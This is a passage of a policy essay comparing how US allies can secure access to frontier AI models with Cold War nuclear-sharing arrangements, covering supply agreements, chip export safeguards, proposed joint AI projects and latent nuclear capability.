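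Leicht says such agreements should deal with three dangers. First, an importer can be "iteratively gouged" as the supplier raises prices or holds back the best version, so it should keep the ability to switch suppliers. Second, its supply can be "pinched" if the developer needs the same chips for a training run or for customers at home. Buying from hosts in several countries helps, as does having some domestic compute. Third, the supplier can cut the importer off. He thinks nobody can rule this out at a bearable cost, but a government could run its most sensitive work in its own secure data centres, under suitable contracts, and keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback.

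Competition between supplier and buyer for computing capacity has no close nuclear counterpart. A missile aboard a British submarine does not compete with American needs from day to day, but a chip processing a British hospital's requests could instead be used to train the developer's next model. A buyer also cannot stockpile hosted AI as it can uranium.

The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation, gives similar advice in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026). In the foreword, Blair writes that leaders should "resist the urge to own every model and data centre" and secure access to frontier systems instead. The paper cites estimates that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent. Only 32 countries have specialised AI data centres. The paper treats sovereignty as a matter of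 having choices, and argues that no state can maximise control, capability and policy consistency at the same time.

Song and colleagues advise governments not only to buy American but also to combine their purchases to bargain better, insist on systems that work with several suppliers, and keep enough compute at home for health care and national security. They also warn about companies that sell "sovereignty as a service", meaning local data centres and legal arrangements that look independent but deepen the customer's reliance. The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells cloud computing to governments. That does not make the figures wrong, but Oracle would benefit if governments followed the advice.

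One of the paper's examples resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though Song and colleagues do not make the comparison. The United Arab Emirates gets secure access to American frontier compute and in return accepts export controls and limits on its work with China. It gives up a rival supplier but continues to make its own models.

American officials have their own reasons to sell AI to allies, since they hope these countries will build their AI industries on American technology and adopt its standards. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, describe an export programme that offers foreign buyers finance and technical staff and brings their leading AI companies into American systems. They warn that fear of a "kill switch" is pushing allies towards their own systems, and they want Washington to agree contingency plans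 with its partners. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of American leadership, without suggesting that allies should renounce anything.

It is less clear with AI than it was with the bomb whether Washington wants fewer independent owners. President Trump has criticised Europe for falling behind in technology, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. But Leicht told Reed that the United States would be extremely hostile to an allied frontier model and might withhold the chips for it. He still prefers that allies join the American supply chain and become hard to replace in it, although he accepts that only their own frontier model would give them certainty.

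### What allies have been given so far

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models, sometimes before their release. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart ran pre-release tests on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which take part voluntarily. Siddharth Yadav, writing for ORF Middle East, reports that the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, able to complete a simulated attack on a company network from beginning to end.

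British ministers therefore learn about some dangers earlier than ministers in most other countries. The institute can try to persuade a developer to fix a problem, but it cannot prevent a release, and its access for testing does not give British hospitals or armed forces the right to use the model. Its position is a little like an ally's in the Nuclear Planning Group, except that no treaty or alliance entitles it to that access.

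The release of Mythos showed how different testing a model is from being supplied with it. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but released it only to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was so good at finding software flaws. It had found flaws in the OpenBSD operating system that experts had missed for 27 years. Members could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model, while everyone else had to wait.

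Anthropic wanted to expand the programme to 120 organisations. The White House blocked the expansion, citing national security and a shortage of computing capacity, so Leicht's "pinch" was already one of the stated reasons for refusing access. When Yadav wrote, Anthropic had not publicly named any member from outside the United States. Germany's central bank asked for European access, and a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament, "do not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model".

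In June, after Washington had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, G7 leaders discussed an exemption for "trusted partners". The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report based on unnamed diplomats, says that delegates raised the idea mainly with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and that the partners could be countries or companies. The government of a country that qualified could presumably choose who used the models there, but if only companies qualified, Washington could choose them one at a time.

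Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Macron appealed to American self-interest, saying nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could stop at any moment. This is probably the allies' best argument, although it is strongest for ordinary commercial models. A government that fears a model's use in cyberattacks may be willing to lose some sales.

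Washington lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Axios reported that Anthropic still planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access at its discretion. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help to set the controls rather than simply have them imposed, but the allies did not get that role.

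### The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal

Leicht thinks the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States signed in September 2025, comes closest to the framework he wants. It covers AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. The two governments intend to share computing power for research, promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and have their AI testing institutes work together. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal.

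The White House's memorandum of understanding with the British government creates no legal obligations, commits neither side to spend anything, and contains no promise to supply a model or a chip. It was to take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, so disputes about other issues could block cooperation on AI.

Those disputes came within three months. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reports that the United States suspended the deal in December 2025 and demanded progress on trade. British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials. In February 2026 the two governments resumed work on the nuclear part, but the AI and quantum parts remained stalled, according to *СМИ* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti.

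Kirkwood (2026) writes in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was still partial by late October. Talks on Britain's online safety rules and its 2 per cent tax on large digital companies had stalled, and some of the promised investment had fallen through. Press reports in August said the government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was willing to discuss the tax. British customers could still buy American models under ordinary contracts while the deal was suspended, so Washington was withholding closer cooperation, not the technology. But it was using a technology agreement to press for changes to British tax and safety law.

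Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale* criticised the deal as an unnecessary surrender. It argues that Britain had strong universities, valuable health data and plenty of AI talent, and that no one had forced it to rely more heavily on American firms. Leicht would answer that those strengths are not enough to build a frontier model. Both may be right, because even without a frontier model of its own, Britain had something to offer and could have asked for a firmer promise than the memorandum contains.

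Defence cooperation has gone ahead separately. In September 2026 the UK and US defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems that includes protecting critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

### Pax Silica and the agreements of November 2026

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the opening of the declaration, which uses "super intelligence" for AI. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the American government adopted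 that name after an order from Trump.

The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but their more definite commitments concern protection. They agree on which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive, undertake to guard them together, and plan five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and AI adoption. The Tribune's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* lists ports, energy networks and communications systems among the things to protect. Neither the State Department's announcement nor The Tribune's summary mentions a guaranteed number of chips or a right to use any model.

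*Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (Israel National News) quotes Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, welcoming the declaration as "Collaborative Sovereignty". For a country with a strong technology industry, joint work may bring more control than isolation would. The Philippines expects to join by the end of 2026 and has offered a 4,000-acre industrial zone for electronics manufacturing. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that development at the project's first site has faced controversy over alleged environmental damage and the displacement of farming and fishing communities. Membership may therefore harm some people who will never use a frontier model.

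Three days before the San Francisco signing, Britain and Norway made a smaller agreement without the United States. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits them to exploring shared hosting of public computing, joint military AI and cooperation on testing. Norway has plenty of clean electricity, and Leicht names it among the places that could host AI for other countries. Shared hosting would make a shortage at any one host less harmful, but most of the chips and frontier models would still come from American companies.

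### Chips in return for safeguards

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for exports of AI chips. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, were each limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with Washington, and approved companies could buy more if they met strict standards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

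The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected to the burden on American firms and to treating dozens of friendly countries as second-class. The middle tier had included Poland, a NATO member, and five of America's nine partners in the San Francisco Declaration (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates). Few countries can have based plans on the published limits before the rule was withdrawn.

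A few months before the rule, Belfield (2024) proposed a more durable scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced AI chips would export them in large quantities only to states that met agreed safeguards. An international AI agency would set the safeguards and check compliance. The agreement is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with chips in place of nuclear material. Belfield has also proposed that allies develop frontier AI together, but the chip agreement could exist without a joint project.

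Belfield argues that chips would be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item of nuclear equipment covered by international export guidelines has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments could start the scheme. He estimates that the controls would cover roughly one in 400,000 chips. Buyers also need each new generation of chips to keep up. Leicht considers it dangerous for importers that AI cannot be stockpiled, but Belfield thinks this would make the agreement enforceable.

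The scheme would develop in stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity in an international register.
2. Suppliers record who holds it, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chip itself.
4. Exporters withhold large quantities from states that do not accept the safeguards.

One possible feature would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message, since a signal takes longer to travel farther. Another would make the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received electronic permission from outside. This is close to the lock on an American bomb in Germany, and an importer might dislike it for the same reason. Belfield also describes a way to give several parties a veto, so that the chips would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it electronically. Allies included among those parties would have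 a dual key of their own, whereas the January 2025 rule gave them nothing comparable.

Belfield acknowledges that states might smuggle chips, learn to train models with fewer of them or develop their own supply. He replies that existing export controls already create these incentives. He also expects critics to object that the agreement would divide the world unfairly, as many states say the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, and that China would see it as hostile. He points out that China could at least regain access by accepting safeguards. Beijing seems very unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its data centres on those terms.

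Members would give up less under the agreement than under the nuclear treaty. Under Article II, most states gave up any prospect of owning nuclear weapons, whereas a state that met Belfield's safeguards could buy the chips and train a frontier model itself. Aschenbrenner's plan, in which a wider group would abandon superintelligence projects in return for the technology's benefits, is closer to the nuclear treaty's bargain.

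### What the supplier has promised

| Arrangement | Is the supplier legally bound? | Does it promise supply? | What say does the ally have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles in Britain | By an agreement between governments | Yes, 60 missiles | A veto on use, none on withdrawal |
| American bombs in NATO countries | By agreements with each host | No fixed number | A veto on use by its own aircraft, and a voice in planning |
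| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | A general duty to share civil technology | A voice at conferences, and a right to leave |
| British testing of AI models | No | No, access is for testing | Advice to the developer |
| Technology Prosperity Deal | No | No | Joint meetings |
| January 2025 chip rule | No, the US could repeal it alone | No, it permitted sales within limits | Could negotiate a higher limit |
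| Project Glasswing | Only by any contracts with members | To selected organisations | None over who joins |
| San Francisco Declaration | It is a declaration, not a treaty | No stated quantity | Working groups |
| Belfield's chip agreement (proposed) | Yes, if states adopted it | Permission to buy, if compliant | A possible veto on training runs |

In the nuclear cases, the United States accepted firm duties when it wanted something only an ally could give, such as launch sites in England or a promise not to build a bomb. Its allies also have things it needs for AI, including Dutch chip-making machines and Korean memory chips. Leicht urges them to use these in negotiations. Yet the European Union and several of its members joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, while Washington was restricting their access to frontier models. They would have had more leverage to seek a supply guarantee before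 they joined.

A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American systems where they can, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Bhadelia has an interest in that conclusion. But the strategy is a reasonable response to agreements that bind the ally but leave the supplier free.

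An access agreement could protect an ally better by requiring notice before supply stops. Under the Technology Prosperity Deal, a government's withdrawal takes effect 180 days after it gives written notice, unless the two sides agree another date. Freedman thinks Britain could maintain Trident without difficulty for about that long if American support ended. But the notice period did not protect Britain in December 2025, because the deal depended on progress in the trade talks and the United States could suspend it without notice.

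## The case for owning a frontier AI system, alone or jointly

An ally that cannot get a binding promise of supply may conclude that it has to own the technology. The fullest statement of that view comes from someone who doubts it. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, wrote it in June, just after Washington's export-control order had shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

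1. The best AI systems give whoever controls them a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. Allies cannot rely on the United States to keep supplying those systems.
3. A national system that lags behind the best does not make up for losing access to it.
4. A state that wants to remain independent must therefore own a frontier system, however much it costs.

Leicht asks readers to assume the decisive advantage without proof. He says more about American unreliability, which he thinks does not depend on hostility. The June order dealt with a cybersecurity problem at home, and he thinks officials barely considered its effect on allies. Being a better ally cannot protect a country from accidental harm. He also does not expect shared economic interests to restrain a president who acts on short-term domestic concerns while Congress does nothing.

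He rejects cheaper national models whether or not Washington restricts access to the best systems. A country might fund a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. If Washington restricts access, the follower can no longer study the systems it is copying or train its models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. It also has worse AI agents to write its code. If Washington allows access, importing the best systems is cheaper than funding a follower.

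The dilemma omits the options between its two extremes. Washington lifted the June restrictions within weeks, and a ministry running a French model on its own computers would have kept working in the meantime. Leicht accepts this elsewhere when he recommends keeping Mistral as a shared fallback. He would presumably answer that a fallback protects against disruption but does not make a country independent. That is true, but many governments may want only that protection.

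Leicht's conclusion needs a fourth premise, that a state which tries to build a frontier system has a fair chance of succeeding. He guesses that the attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. A group of countries that spent this and came second would, on his own reasoning, have gained very little, and it would also have annoyed Washington. Leicht writes that critics dispute only the premises and that nobody contests the logic, but someone could accept all three of his premises and still prefer to bargain for access.

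Leicht invites readers to take the essay either as a plan or as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes an idea by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. He doubts the premises himself, though he thinks the evidence for them is growing, and he expects that in the real world "none of this will happen".

### Calls for a national or European model

Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, had made a more modest case a month before the order, in sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Asked how Europe could compete, he said that it obviously could not do so without foreign suppliers. He wanted legislators to think about leverage instead of treating sovereignty as isolation. He argued that Europe cannot put pressure on the United States if it imports all its digital services from there, but can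 if it makes some of them and exports a few. He warned that France would otherwise become a vassal state.

Mensch gave defence as the clearest case. Armies already use AI to gather intelligence and make decisions in battle, and a country that has to import it may be refused access. He also considered it unthinkable to let Anthropic's Mythos scan the French army's software for flaws, because a foreign company would then see the code.

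Mensch's company, Mistral, can install its software on a customer's own machines instead of hosting it, and he said it claims no right to oversee what the defence ministry does with its products. The ministry would then hold the model and decide on its use, much as Britain does with a Trident missile at sea, and could keep running it if Mistral stopped supplying new versions. Mensch did not make the comparison with Trident. When he spoke of deterrence, he meant conventional deterrence, and his example was Russian drones.

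Mensch sells the product he was recommending, and some of his claims need caution. He told the inquiry that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities credited to Mythos, but he presented no tests. If he is right, Leicht's third premise is weaker than it looks, because a less advanced model would be enough for one of the most sensitive tasks. Mensch's economic figures are even less reliable. He predicted that Europe would soon spend about 1 trillion a year on AI, then put the figure at 8 trillion. He based the second figure on €10,000 for each of 400 million people, which comes to €4 trillion.

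The inquiry adopted its report on 8 July after hearing 112 people. According to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* (2026), the inquiry described France as "vassalisée" (reduced to a vassal) and made 18 recommendations.

Some French commentary on AI refers to the country's nuclear weapons. One account of the worldview of France's political and technical elites treats the nuclear test of 1960, the withdrawal from NATO's command in 1966 and state support for Mistral as expressions of the same refusal to depend on a superpower. This independence left France free to disagree with Washington, as it did over Iraq in 2003. Germany also opposed that war, though it hosted American nuclear weapons and had none of its own.

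The French example also fits badly with Leicht's third premise, that second place is worth little. De Gaulle distrusted the American guarantee for reasons much like Leicht's, but he did not think France needed the best nuclear force, because a small arsenal was enough to make attacking France extremely dangerous. If AI worked the same way, a national model some distance behind the leaders would be enough, and France might already have one. If Leicht is right about second place, the French bomb gives less support to the case for owning a frontier system than its admirers suppose.

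British ministers have used "sovereign AI" to mean something less ambitious than owning a frontier system. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, proposed a Sovereign AI unit to increase Britain's stake in frontier AI. That stake can take the form of shares in promising companies or control of useful data, and does not require a British rival to the leading American models. The plan does not base its case on Trident. A stricter policy requiring military AI to be British would benefit defence contractors such as BAE Systems, which builds Britain's missile submarines.

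### The uranium plant that three countries agreed to share

Hardly any middle power could pay for a frontier model alone, so the more serious proposals involve sharing one. Cold War allies twice tried to share nuclear weapons.

In November 1957, a year after Suez and a few weeks after Sputnik, the French, West German and Italian defence ministers secretly agreed to develop modern weapons together, including nuclear ones. France wanted help paying for a uranium enrichment plant. West Germany could take part without breaking its promise to make no nuclear weapons on its own territory, because the plant would be in France. Italy did not want its neighbours to go ahead without it. The ministers, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, Franz Josef Strauss and Paolo Emilio Taviani, met again in Rome in April 1958 and agreed that France and West Germany would each pay 45 per cent of the cost and Italy 10 per cent.

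They did not settle who would own any bombs made with the uranium. The French government could present the plan to its partners as a European project while still assuming that the weapons would be French, and Strauss could hope for more.

De Gaulle returned to power that June and stopped the nuclear cooperation within weeks, because he wanted France alone to own the bomb. The agreements were between ministers and no parliament had ratified them, so they were easy to cancel. France also had the site and the engineers, and it built the plant at Pierrelatte at its own expense. Germany and Italy had no part of the project that they could take with them.

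By then, NATO's new stock of American warheads gave West Germany a part in nuclear defence without a French partner. Britain got a better arrangement three months after the Rome meeting, when it signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States.

### The fleet that nobody could agree how to fire

The United States proposed the other scheme itself, hoping that a share in a common force would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. The Eisenhower administration suggested the idea in 1960, and the Kennedy administration pursued it seriously after Nassau. By 1963 the planned Multilateral Force had 25 surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles. The participating countries would own the ships and missiles jointly, and sailors from at least three countries would serve on every ship.

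The mixed crews were meant partly to prevent any government from ordering its ship home in a crisis, since most of the people on board would answer to other governments. In a demonstration in 1964 and 1965, an American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, sailed with a crew from seven countries and showed that the idea could work at sea.

The participants never settled who could fire the missiles. Washington intended to keep a veto. If the other main participants had vetoes too, Moscow might doubt that they would all agree in time. A majority vote would have been quicker, but it would have required Congress to let other governments fire nuclear weapons over a president's objection. Some American officials hinted that the United States might give up its veto if Europe united politically, but this only postponed the problem, and nobody knew when Europe would unite.

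The allies would have paid a large share of the cost of a force that they could not use without Washington's permission. They already had a cheaper arrangement of this kind for the bombs on their airfields. West Germany remained interested, mainly because it hoped the force would bring it a status closer to Britain's. France opposed the force, Britain's new Labour government offered a rival plan in late 1964, and the Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons. In December 1964 President Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies, and the scheme faded over the next two years.

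The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons then ruled out most of the remaining ways to create a shared force. The United States told its allies that, as an exception, a future federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of France or Britain. On that reading, European countries could own a bomb together only after forming a single government to decide on its use.

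### Four proposals for sharing AI

Belfield proposed a project close in structure to the Multilateral Force, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together with the leading companies. His main template is the F-35 fighter programme, which ranked partner countries in three tiers by what they contributed, though he also mentions Polaris and Trident. The computing clusters would be in the United States under American guard. Belfield considers several voting systems but expects the American government to reject any that could let it be outvoted, so the allies would probably have to settle for being informed and consulted.

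The project could give allied users hosted access to the finished model, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or public bodies in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it to their own users. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. The licence holders would likewise accept monitoring to stop them copying the weights or retraining the model for dangerous uses. This would give an ally much more than a hosted service, though less than full ownership.

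Belfield expects Washington to listen to its allies because they could always leave. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, in which he says allies had no part in decisions. That slightly overstates the case, because the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a right of consent. An ally that left the AI project would also have to leave the computers in America. Belfield ranks his project above a private or purely national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

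Belfield thinks that if the United States refused to include its allies, they might threaten to build a system without it. They have Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and plenty of electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls this very much a second-best option, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw. He doubts that Britain or France would extend their own nuclear protection to East Asia instead.

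In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) favor a project without the United States. They argue that states without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers can restrict the service, take their data or dictate terms, or hold back from adopting AI and fall behind economically and militarily. The 29 contributors, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want countries to pool chips, data and researchers instead. They cite Airbus and scientific projects such as the particle physics laboratory CERN as precedents. They mention nuclear technology only as a case in which governments restricted transfers for security reasons.

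Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about what the partners could bring, reporting that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this count treats a Canadian who has spent ten years at an American company as someone Canada might persuade to return. The partners' shortage of chips is harder to dismiss. According to the memo's chart, the G7 countries other than the United States have the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000.

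They suggest that the partnership could make up for having fewer chips with new methods and a narrower focus, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Mistral have done. Europe 2031 (2026), a scenario about European decline, treats that idea as a mistake, because a developer with more chips can find and use new methods too. That seems right as long as both sides can learn of the same methods. A small developer would need an approach its richer rivals could not copy.

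The Oxford memo leaves most questions of control to the founding countries. They might license the models to members, run them centrally or publish them. Members could share rights equally or in proportion to what they paid. The memo proposes appointed leaders who can act quickly under the supervision of member states, and it has no rule for members that leave. It argues that a joint project would be a more dependable supplier than a single country, because states with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from others.

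Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", since even a failed attempt would leave behind data centres and trained staff. Leicht thinks this reasoning is fatal, because governments would use it to justify a smaller project that could never reach the frontier. They disagree less than this suggests, since Abecassis and colleagues also concede that only a competitive model would protect the project's members from dependency and weakness.

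### Leicht's coalition and its defences

Leicht would begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He would leave places open for Britain, Japan and South Korea, which he thinks are too dependent on American protection to be reliable members. Other countries could buy guaranteed access but would not get a vote.

A single company, run by a small group of star researchers, would build the model. It would absorb the useful parts of Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, but Leicht does not want either to lead it, because he thinks top researchers see them as having failed. Each government would appoint a "czar" of ministerial rank to deal with the company and keep politicians from interfering in its technical work. The states would own most of the company at first, as European governments did with Airbus.

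He does not say where the weights would be kept or who could forbid a particular use. He expects some members to want secure data centres in their own countries for national security work, so copies of the weights would probably be kept in several countries.

Leicht gives more thought to keeping the members together. Members would hand over most of their money, staff and computing capacity at the start, under terms that prevent them from taking these back if they leave. With limits on selling shares early as well, a country that left would lose its investment. The agreements of 1957 and 1958 had no such penalty for France, which lost only its partners' future payments.

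The coalition would still need American chips and, at first, American AI agents to help write its software. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield". If the US government stopped chip sales to the project, the members would stop supplying materials and machines that American chip production needs, above all the lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia would suffer first and, he hopes, would lobby the White House to allow the sales.

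The shield depends on American officials thinking they are so far ahead that the project is not worth a fight, so it would be weakest just when the project began to succeed. It would also use up leverage that the allies could otherwise use to get better access to American models. Leicht admits that this is a very risky bet and that it would put all the middle powers' advantages into one project.

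Europe 2031 recommends that a coalition of middle powers use its place in the supply chain to secure access to frontier models. It also recommends building tens of gigawatts of new data centres in Europe, partly with American companies in return for guaranteed access. It says Europe probably can no longer compete in large language models. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* quotes Daan Juijn, one of the scenario's writers, as saying that European companies would ideally own the data centres.

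*Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* objects that the Europe 2031 scenario spends several acts on the harms of dependence and then recommends more American infrastructure. A data centre in Ireland or the Netherlands would still run American models on American chips, and an American cloud company would operate it. The host country would have the equipment on its soil but could not use it alone, just as Germany cannot use the American nuclear bombs at Büchel alone.

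In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner criticises the scenario for showing only one way governments could be wrong, which is to ignore a real danger. They could also commit themselves to preparing for a danger that never arrives. The scenario is fiction, so it cannot show which mistake is more likely. It also does not independently support Leicht's fears, because Europe 2031 acknowledges that his advice "heavily shaped" the storyline.

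### Who could leave, and with what

| Arrangement | Who would hold the weapon or the weights | Who would decide on use | What would stop a member leaving for a deal with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-Italian-German agreements, 1957–58 | Left open; the plant was to be in France | Left open | Nothing |
| NATO Multilateral Force | The participants jointly, on ships with mixed crews | Never settled; the United States wanted a veto | It was already a deal with Washington; mixed crews stopped anyone taking a ship |
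| Belfield's US-led project | The project in the United States, and perhaps licensed bodies in member states | Mainly the United States; licence holders within set limits | It would already be a deal with Washington; members could leave |
| Oxford partnership | For the founders to decide | For the founders to decide | No stated rule |
| Leicht's coalition | A jointly owned company, probably with copies in several countries | Not stated | Loss of money, staff and shares already committed |
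| Europe 2031's coalition | The American developer, on machines in Europe | The user, within the supplier's terms | No stated rule |

The Multilateral Force failed over the question of who would decide to fire its missiles. The AI proposals are vague on the equivalent question, but they may be able to leave more of it open. Members of the force would have had minutes to make a single decision with consequences for all of them. People would use a shared AI model millions of times a day, and most of those uses would not affect other members. Members with their own copies could each decide for themselves, but they would still need a common rule for a few cases, such as a cyberattack by one member that might bring retaliation on the others, or a decision to publish the weights.

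Separate copies would also protect members from each other. If one country kept the only copy, it could do to its partners what France did in 1958, and they would have replaced an American supplier with a European one. But every extra copy gives thieves another target. A departing member could also keep its copy or hand it to Washington in a private deal, whereas sailors leaving a mixed-crew ship could not have taken the missiles with them. Under Leicht's penalties, a departing member would lose its money, but the remaining members would not get the weights back.

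He acknowledges that a private deal might be tempting. The United States could offer a close ally large data centres and an exemption from export controls, and he names Britain as an obvious candidate. A penalty would deter Britain only if it outweighed that offer, and Washington could raise the offer to make up for the penalty. Britain took a similar deal at Nassau, where it accepted American missiles on terms that no other ally could use. A few weeks later de Gaulle vetoed Britain's application to join the European Economic Community, partly because he thought it had chosen the United States over Europe.

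## The case for being able to build one quickly

A shared frontier project would require its members to spend enormous sums before they knew whether Washington would ever cut them off. With nuclear weapons, some countries avoided committing so early by acquiring a latent capability and postponing the decision to build. France was in this position after its parliament approved the reactors at Marcoule in 1952. It went on to build a bomb, but other countries have kept a latent capability for decades without building one.

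A country with a plant that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium is most of the way to a bomb. The American political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann reports in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that countries have needed about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of fissile material.

### Japan and Sweden

Japan has no nuclear weapons and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has a large nuclear power industry that recycles plutonium from used fuel. According to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), the country owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, with about 9.9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the stock in Japan alone could supply more than 1,200 bombs. IAEA inspectors monitor it, and the agency concluded in June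 2026 that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* (2026) wrongly calls this plutonium weapons-grade. Only about two-thirds of the stock in Japan is fissile isotopes, while weapons-grade plutonium is usually more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. A bomb made from Japan's plutonium could still work but would be harder to design. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, told the institute that Japan could assemble a uranium bomb in six months to a year, but a plutonium bomb would probably take up to two years. Building a force able to survive an attack would take much longer.

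The Korea Economic Institute describes Japan's position as deliberate hedging. The Japanese government says it keeps plutonium only for specific purposes and wants to reduce the stock, though it used none in 2025. Other governments have to take the capability into account whatever Japan intends.

Sweden went further towards a bomb and then turned back. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the commander of the armed forces, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for them. Sweden had its own uranium and planned to build heavy-water reactors, which could make electricity and plutonium without imported fuel. In June 1958 the CIA judged that France, Canada and Sweden were the only countries without the bomb that could have one within five years.

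The governing Social Democrats were divided, so Prime Minister Tage Erlander put off the decision. Research continued, officially to learn how to protect the country from nuclear attack, and the government called its policy "freedom of action". Over the next decade the armed forces came to see that bombs would take money from aircraft and other weapons. The United States also offered enriched reactor fuel for peaceful use, which weakened the case for heavy-water reactors. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and wound down the research. As the specialists moved to other work, the country gradually lost its ability to build a bomb quickly.

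### Insurance and bargaining power

A latent capability is partly insurance. If a country loses its protector or faces a more dangerous neighbour, it can build a bomb sooner than it could from nothing.

Being able to build a bomb quickly can also help a country bargain with its protector. The United States has usually opposed new nuclear powers, even among its allies, so it has a reason to make its guarantee more convincing to an ally that could build a bomb. Richard Samuels, a specialist on Japan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Korea Economic Institute that the Japanese never found the guarantee completely credible, which is why they keep asking for more assurance.

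In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) finds that some countries won concessions from superpowers by threatening to acquire a bomb, while many others failed. According to New Books Network's podcast page on the book, he argues that a country needs enough capacity to make the threat believable, but with too much it can no longer convincingly promise to stop. He puts the best position around the point where a country becomes able to produce fissile material. His cases include Japan and West Germany.

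The programme also has to be active enough for other governments to notice. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, but Fuhrmann finds that only Argentina, which was then working on enrichment, worried other states.

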